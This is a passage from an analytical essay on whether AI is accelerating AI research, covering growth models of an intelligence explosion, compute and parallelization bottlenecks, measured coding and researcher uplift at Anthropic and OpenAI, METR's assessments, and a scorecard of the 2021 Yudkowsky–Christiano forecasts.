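| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 9 months |

Even the slowest acceleration here would be over in less than three years. But the timing depends on λ as well as *r*. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is strange because larger groups tend to duplicate each other's work, so Ord treats 1 as the upper limit for λ. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months.

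The starting pace could matter more. The 17-month figure assumes that research starts at today's pace, but it may already be much faster by the time AI can do all of it. If research were already ten times as fast as today, the first doubling would take two weeks, and a further tenfold increase would take less than two months.

Full automation could cause a large jump in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that the company can generate per day by the 500,000 or so that a model generates on a task that takes a human one workday. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

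Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates of *r* could be wrong. The data come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which missed contributors from neighbouring fields. A more basic problem is that economists have checked these equations against technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion would involve.

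### Acceleration that sustains itself before full automation

Feedback doesn't have to wait until AI can do everything. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first published in July and revised in September, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They find that this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

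- the returns to research effort;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They set the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The effect of capability on research productivity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a one-point gain on the index, such as the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, must make research about 15% more productive.

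For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely too high, but use it as a generous estimate. They spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the 15% threshold over the same 16 points would have required a more than ninefold gain.

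This suggests that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun, but the conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that algorithms improve 2.5 times or 10 times a year, which would move the threshold to 18% or 7% respectively. The 9% gain per point is above the lower threshold. If productivity only doubled, however, each point added 4.4%, which is below every threshold. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose", and the two co-authors who wrote the note say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

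The gain per point also appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI's usefulness for research grows gradually. But if the gain per point rises smoothly past 15%, the acceleration of progress will become self-sustaining without any visible jump in what AI can do.

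People can remain necessary after that point. The 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines efficiency as the amount of AI research labour a chip provides, and capability as what shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. Those tasks eventually limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve. Combining the paper's definitions with the formulas above shows that if *r* is 1.4 and σ is ½, acceleration sustains itself when each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human share by more than about 0.36%. People could still be doing a tenth of the tasks, as long as that share keeps shrinking fast enough.

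Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect it because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two parts of training use equal amounts of computing and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Progress then stalls until AI gets better at improving the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

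Spurts could produce early acceleration with no takeoff afterwards, an outcome that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects. They are most likely in work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Better neural network designs are harder to check, because finding out whether one works may take a large training run.

### Slower loops through chips and money

AI can speed up its own development by improving software, by helping to design chips, and by earning revenue that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the growth equation to several fields whose discoveries help one another. In this model, growth becomes faster than exponential when the combined feedback between fields and through the economy outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

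In this model, growth can become infinite even when no field would reach that point alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Physical limits would slow growth before then, so the date marks when the model stops applying. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if automation advances quickly enough.

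Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware loops are more likely to work but slower, since new chip designs and factories take years. If they are strong enough but the software loop isn't, AI progress could keep accelerating at a pace set largely by construction and manufacturing, much as Christiano expects. A takeoff lasting months needs the software loop to be strong enough.

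### Experiments need chips

The software loop may also run short of computing power for experiments. Twenty million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could generate far more ideas than they could test. How much this would slow the loop depends largely on whether more thinking can replace more experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how far the companies shifted from staff to computing as computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If the elasticity is above 1, research can accelerate after full automation as long as *r* is also above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much research AI workers can do, however many there are.

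Their main estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can replace computing quite easily. When they accounted for near-full-size experiments needing more computing as leading models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0. At 0, labour and experiments would have to grow in fixed proportions, and extra AI researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

Neither figure is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed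 as the companies grew. A constant ratio also implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, which is a particular problem for the lower estimate.

Even a moderate shortage of experiments could greatly limit the speedup. If labour and computing contribute equally at first and the elasticity of substitution between them is ½, unlimited AI labour with the same chips only doubles research effort. The intelligence explosion would then be a modest one-off speedup unless researchers found ways to learn more from each chip.

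One way to speed up research would be to learn more from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test needs. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better methods. But small experiments can mislead. The transformer gives large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with little, so a lab that could run only small tests could have underrated it.

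### Some work has to happen in order

More researchers help only if they can work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the standard equation puts no limit on parallel work, so with enough labour, progress in the equation can be arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a project to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could finish it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again from what they learned.

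AI research has the same problem. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can't make each one arbitrarily short. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and combine their results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps with this, and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents as an example.

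What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the ordinary calculation holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just enough for steady exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, and progress doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell says almost nobody has measured which of these is true. One possible experiment is to give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and measure when extra agents stop helping.

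Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. Copies of an AI can share code and results without years of training, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time gain in research coordination. That gain would make the takeoff more abrupt, even if coordination limits it later.

### Time between generations

Training is the clearest example of work that has to happen in order. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, far less than a three-month training run. If each doubling needed its own three-month run, progress would never exceed one and a half times its original pace. To sustain ten times the pace with three-month runs, each run would have to make the software about a hundred times better.

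Companies can also improve finished models, so not every doubling needs a full training run, but Ord expects each cycle of the feedback loop to take some minimum time. He argues that an AI's ability to rewrite its own prompts in seconds matters little, because these changes affect only a small part of what makes it good at research and would soon stop helping.

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have four phases. First, human research drives steady exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate climbs. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth continues at a high but steady rate. Finally, AI approaches some limit on its abilities and progress levels off.

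In this picture, progress accelerates while AI is taking over research and stops accelerating at full automation. An observer would see the pace build up much as Christiano describes. But Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speedup would deliver as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade. He also doubts that anyone could tell from early data which path AI was on, because small differences near a threshold lead to very different outcomes and measurements of AI ability are still rough.

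### Does earlier acceleration flatten the explosion?

Earlier acceleration makes the explosion happen sooner and can make the jump at full automation smaller, but it does little to prevent the explosion. How much smaller the jump becomes depends mainly on whether chips speed up along with software.

The table shows why, using an example in which full automation arrives when computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency reaches 1,000 times today's level. Without help from AI, each triples every year. The table compares this with a case in which AI doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and one in which it doubles both growth rates. It assumes that algorithmic progress in the first case would jump to 20 times its original pace at full automation. The other figures follow from the growth equation with β at 1 and *r* at about 1.4.

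| | No help from AI | AI speeds up software | AI speeds up software and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation arrives after | 38 months | 25 months | 19 months |
| Algorithms have improved by then | 32 times | 100 times | 32 times |
| Computing power has grown by then | 32 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Pace of software progress just before | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pace just after | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Time until the pace rises another tenfold | 5 weeks | 17 weeks | 5 weeks |

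When AI speeds up only software, full automation arrives a year earlier but with about a third as much computing power. The algorithms must be about three times as good to make up for this, and by then researchers have already found more of the easy improvements. The same amount of AI labour therefore makes progress a third as fast. The pace jumps about threefold instead of twentyfold, and the next tenfold increase takes 17 weeks, which is three times as long but still very fast. Earlier acceleration makes the takeoff more gradual here, as Christiano claims.

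Useful AI earns money that companies spend on computing, so chip progress can speed up along with software research. If both double in speed, full automation arrives in half the time, and the early speedup no longer has the benefit of leaving fewer easy software improvements to find after that point. The jump in research speed at full automation is smaller only because research was already running twice as fast.

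The case where AI mostly speeds up software is probably closer to reality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI already grows about 3.3-fold a year, and doubling that growth rate would take new factories and power plants as well as money. The models therefore give some support to Christiano's claim about a flatter takeoff. They also suggest that early acceleration uses up only part of the possible improvement in software. The extra improvement in the example is less than two doublings, while the 17-month calculation requires nine.

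Those two doublings would matter more if software were close to its limits. With only six doublings left after full automation, progress would peak at about five times its starting pace, and each doubling used up earlier would lower that peak. Nobody knows how many doublings remain. A discovery of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind could also open up new easy improvements just as AI becomes able to look for them, so earlier acceleration would have used up very few of them.

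## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

One input to the growth models is how much AI already helps with research, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's overall progress sped up much less, and AI probably accounts for a speedup of somewhat less than two times. Most of the difference arises because progress also depends on research work other than coding and on the supply of chips for experiments.

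The table gives rough ranges for Anthropic between April and October 2026. Only the first line comes from direct counting.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times in lines, or about 3 to 7 times allowing for wordier code | Company records |
| Coding speedup | 2 to 4 times on important code, about 10 times or more on routine code | Inference from the amount of code |
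| Researcher uplift | 1.5 to 3.5 times, most likely 2 to 3 | Models and surveys |
| Overall research speedup | 1.2 to 2.1 times, most likely 1.5 to 1.8 | Models and an outside assessment |

### Eight times as much code

The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day hardly changed in the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for hours. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

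The code doesn't seem to have become worse. Opinion inside Anthropic varies, but many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the share of sessions in which Claude succeeded without correction rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Another Claude model judged these sessions, so the size of the increase is more reliable than the 76% figure itself.

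Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to the job for that long, so it gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved work.

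OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) contains comparable records. Before June, OpenAI's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

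In an hour, an agent may do what would take a person a day, or only five minutes, so the 3.1 figure doesn't mean that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three more. Agents also still need help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

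The number of experiments run is a closer measure of research than lines of code or hours. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI also had far more chips by then, which would allow more experiments even without AI's help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but it is harder to explain by the increase in chips.

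OpenAI gives no figure for its overall speedup. It expects progress as a whole to accelerate less than these measures, because the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### What researchers report

In its March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the low-value work that people do only because AI makes it easy. The median answer was about four times as much output. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question or their own biases.

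In April, when Anthropic had published little about how it ran the poll, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the same figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt reasoned that if the fourfold gain were literal, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI in exchange for its technical staff working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the real figure was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone, but believed that well-informed Anthropic staff would also put the overall figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

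Greenblatt's earlier estimates were lower still. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before the Mythos announcement, put the speedup for research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by the time it was written, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The wording of such questions greatly affects the answers. Making every employee twice as fast is worth much more than doubling the number of employees, because new people have to coordinate and some research steps must be done in order. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI would give a still higher figure, because that figure includes the full time for "Cadillac tasks".

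METR (2026) had similar complaints about a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the report left out how much AI might speed up research before full automation, the stage Christiano's prediction is about.

In METR's wider survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by 2027. METR warns that surveys have generally found larger productivity gains than field experiments, though nobody knows how much of the difference is due to exaggeration.

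### A trial that became hard to repeat

METR's early-2025 experiment is the main reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

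The slowdown is now out of date. The developers used models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, and their inexperience with the tools explains part of the result. But they also overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and that error is still relevant. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March 2026, the fourfold gain they estimated was actually about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect an error of the same size from a different group using much better tools, but a correction of about that size is plausible.

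METR repeated the experiment later in 2025. Developers from the first experiment finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The trial lost developers who wouldn't work without AI. It also lost many of the tasks that AI helped with most, because participants could leave out tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI makes a developer three times as fast on tasks that would otherwise take up half their time, and doesn't help with the rest. The developer is 1.5 times as fast overall, but the experiment will show no speedup if they leave out the tasks that AI helps with.

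METR thinks late-2025 AI probably sped up these developers, and that the effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks that dropped out. The later results are therefore a poor guide to how large the speedup could be. They also come from open-source maintainers, who do different work from AI researchers and don't have an AI company's internal tools.

### From code to research value

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated researcher uplift by working out how much research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies, without relying on researchers' own estimates of their speed.

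If every project needed a fixed mix of half coding and half other work, even instant coding would only double researchers' output, so they couldn't produce eight times as much code. Anthropic's researchers must therefore either be getting some value from a different mix of work or be producing a lot of code that isn't worth having.

Kwa first assumes that they use their time well and that the new code is as good, line for line, as the old. The simplest standard model of production with two inputs, known as Cobb–Douglas, gives

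research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The result depends heavily on β, rising from 1.9 at β = 0.3 to 4.3 at β = 0.7. Kwa is quite uncertain about the right value and uses 0.5 for simplicity. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before coding agents.

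The result depends much less on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well code can replace other work. This is surprising because the elasticity usually makes a big difference in such models. The table shows the results of Kwa's calculation for different elasticities, always with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
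|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Their code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good replacement, they spend much more of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup produces the same output. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase, but would cancel less well at a threefold or fiftyfold increase. The top row also looks unrealistic, since it implies that Anthropic's researchers code for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour day.

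Next, Kwa drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, than with code that could ruin a training run. If the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 for plausible mixes of the two. In these cases, people with AI write low-stakes code about 9 to 45 times as fast, and high-stakes code about 2 to 4 times as fast.

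The largest doubt is whether eight times as many lines contain eight times as much useful code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Only ten developers had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't, and the models are long out of date. Dividing eight by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code and an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08.

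Kwa thinks wordy AI code is unlikely to inflate the count by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level. That rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later increase should be real.

Other extra code works but adds little. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. People may also write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun. Both effects are hard to correct for, but most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on such work. If they choose sensibly, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of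 the work they would have done instead.

After these adjustments, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though other METR staff disagree with the assumptions. The estimate includes only AI's help with coding. If AI also made the rest of research 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

A commenter on Kwa's note raises a more basic problem. The commenter's team can test more product ideas than before, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often. A research group in that position would merge far more code without making discoveries much faster. The model would not capture this, because it is based on the assumption that researchers write more code only when the code is worth their time.

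### From researchers to overall progress

AI research also depends on chips. Greenblatt suggests that the speed of research grows with both labour and the computing power available for experiments, roughly as

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

To isolate AI's contribution, we hold computing power fixed. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this formula to explain how Anthropic could be right that its progress had not doubled even though its researchers had become more than twice as productive.

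In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt adds a step that Kwa leaves out. Only about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the remaining third comes from using more computing power for training, which faster research doesn't directly increase. The speedup of progress as a whole is therefore

⅔ × (speedup of algorithmic research) + ⅓

This lowers the result again. The table applies both steps to the different estimates of uplift.

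| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic research | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 (the staff poll) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 | 2.5 times | 2 times |

Even taken at face value, the staff poll implies that overall progress is less than twice as fast. But Greenblatt isn't sure of the weights, and also finds a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an uplift of 2.83, those weights would make overall progress 1.2 or 1.7 times as fast.

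On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allotted to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. They evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, so labour wasn't the only limit on their research. We can't determine from this whether the weight on computing should be 0.3 or 0.7, but a weight near zero would be hard to believe.

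Anthropic's estimate implies a much lower weight on labour. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of Anthropic's overall pace of progress, with gains mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it had seen. If that gain was fourfold, doubling progress would take a fortyfold gain, compared with 5.3-fold in Greenblatt's estimate and, by Greenblatt's reading, about eightfold in the AI Futures Project's model. The weight on labour in Greenblatt's formula would then have to be about 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical. A simpler explanation than such a low weight is that Anthropic didn't treat its poll as a measure of true uplift.

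By August, Anthropic's position had changed. Its public risk report still put the speedup below two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true speedup was above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

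The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but Anthropic uses a doubling as a threshold for concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

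Kwa also points out that a threshold that counts only AI's contribution can understate how fast research is moving. Computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research speed by about 1.6 a year in Greenblatt's formula. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, effective research inputs would grow about fivefold, but AI would account for only a doubling. Research might speed up by less than that if problems get harder.

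### Faster progress before AI could help much

If AI has made research faster, models should be improving faster too. METR tracks this by the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, this length at first doubled about every seven months, which is about a 3-fold increase per year. They find that since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, or about 16-fold per year. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, or about 8-fold per year.

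Anthropic's own examples show why the cause is hard to identify. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours. Task length therefore doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Three models are far too few to establish a trend, but the fast growth clearly began before coding agents wrote much of anyone's code.

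Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by about 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

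AI's help with research contributed little to this large acceleration. The next acceleration could also come from a new training method, and on a graph it might look just like the start of a feedback loop.

The measurements are also getting worse. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. In *METR Time Horizons*, an online post that puts the growth at tenfold a year, a reader suggests that noise may have inflated the latest scores.

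Even with perfect scores, any claim that progress has doubled would depend on the choice of scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius do for heat. Progress across Anthropic's three models slowed by a third in the second year when counted in doublings, but the second year's gain was seven times the first's when counted in hours of work. Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2021, when he asked what the Y-axis would be, and the data since then haven't resolved it.

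### The jump at Mythos Preview

The model Mythos Preview did the most to convince people of a recent acceleration, with an eight-point jump on a capability index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* fits two straight lines to scores on such an index, one before a chosen date and a steeper one after it. With one choice of date, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With another, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. We can't learn much about the size of the acceleration from this estimate, because it more than doubles depending on the date chosen.

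Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, made the jump look less like a new trend. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, while Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, within the normal error. Opus 4.7 came later, so its developers should have had at least as much help from AI. Something specific to Mythos Preview therefore probably explains part of its jump.

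Mythos Preview's size is an obvious possible explanation for the jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that the model was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain. In that case, spending would explain the jump better than automated research would. Testing this requires knowing how much computing power went into each model, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

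### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR saw those figures during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, which ended on 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

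METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The baseline period starts just before the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found, so it already includes most of the gains from the first reasoning models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the new acceleration. This is strong evidence against Todd's explanation for the year as a whole, though Mythos Preview may still have benefited from its size.

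The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's models were also getting close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes further improvement harder to see.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's added help would have been 1.2 times the baseline, so the research speedup from AI was about 1.7 (2/1.2). The speedup would be 1.2 if the pace had risen to 1.3 times the baseline, and 2.1 if it had risen to 3 times. AI's full effect is a little larger, because AI was already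 helping somewhat during the baseline period.

A speedup of 1.7 is higher than the 1.4 that follows from Kwa's estimate and both of Greenblatt's steps. In Greenblatt's formula, it corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 3.5. Researchers may have reached that by the autumn, since Kwa's figure describes the spring and the amount of code was rising fast. Labour may also matter more than Greenblatt assumes, or METR may have given AI too much credit. The two estimates are uncertain enough that they don't contradict each other.

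Outsiders can't settle this by checking METR's reasoning, because the redacted evidence includes its estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

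METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The speedup so far has therefore come mainly from people working with AI.

Christiano's prediction is about the whole field, where the evidence of acceleration is weaker. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 times for Anthropic's models to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

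## How the 2021 forecasts have fared and what would separate the two views

In their September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano each made remarks about AI research that can now be checked against five years of progress. The table lists the main ones and how they had fared by late 2026, when AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic by somewhat less than a factor of two.

| Who | What he said in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
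|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Poor coding assistants will come first, then better ones that speed up coding very significantly | Came true |
| Christiano | AI will automate AI research gradually, before any takeoff | True so far |
| Christiano | Codex will earn under $10 million a year at first, then double every year | Right direction, far too slow |
| Christiano | Google will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research | Not yet |
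| Christiano | Nvidia will lose its large lead in AI chips | Wrong so far |
| Yudkowsky | Codex will jump in ability over the years, and others will imitate it | Came true, though the size of the jumps is disputable |
| Yudkowsky | Codex could stagnate for five years, or leap ahead within two | Did not stagnate |
| Yudkowsky | A powerful prototype could appear without earlier versions having automated much AI research | Has not happened |
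| Yudkowsky | AI will do all AI research only after the end of the world | Untested |
| Yudkowsky | His model more or less prohibits AI revenue and investment in the trillions before the end | Revenue is still far below this |

### Christiano's forecasts

Christiano deserves clear credit for the forecast about coding. When he made it, he thought Codex was still useless, and Yudkowsky hadn't tried it. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Early in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have an even chance of completing some easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas but take a person years or decades. But Christiano didn't say when the coding speedup would come or how large it would be, so his forecast was hard to get wrong unless coding tools stayed poor or a takeoff came first.

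His forecast of gradual automation, which bears more directly on the dispute, has also held up. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the leading American companies have begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering. People still direct most of the work, so the forecast has come true only for the early part of automation.

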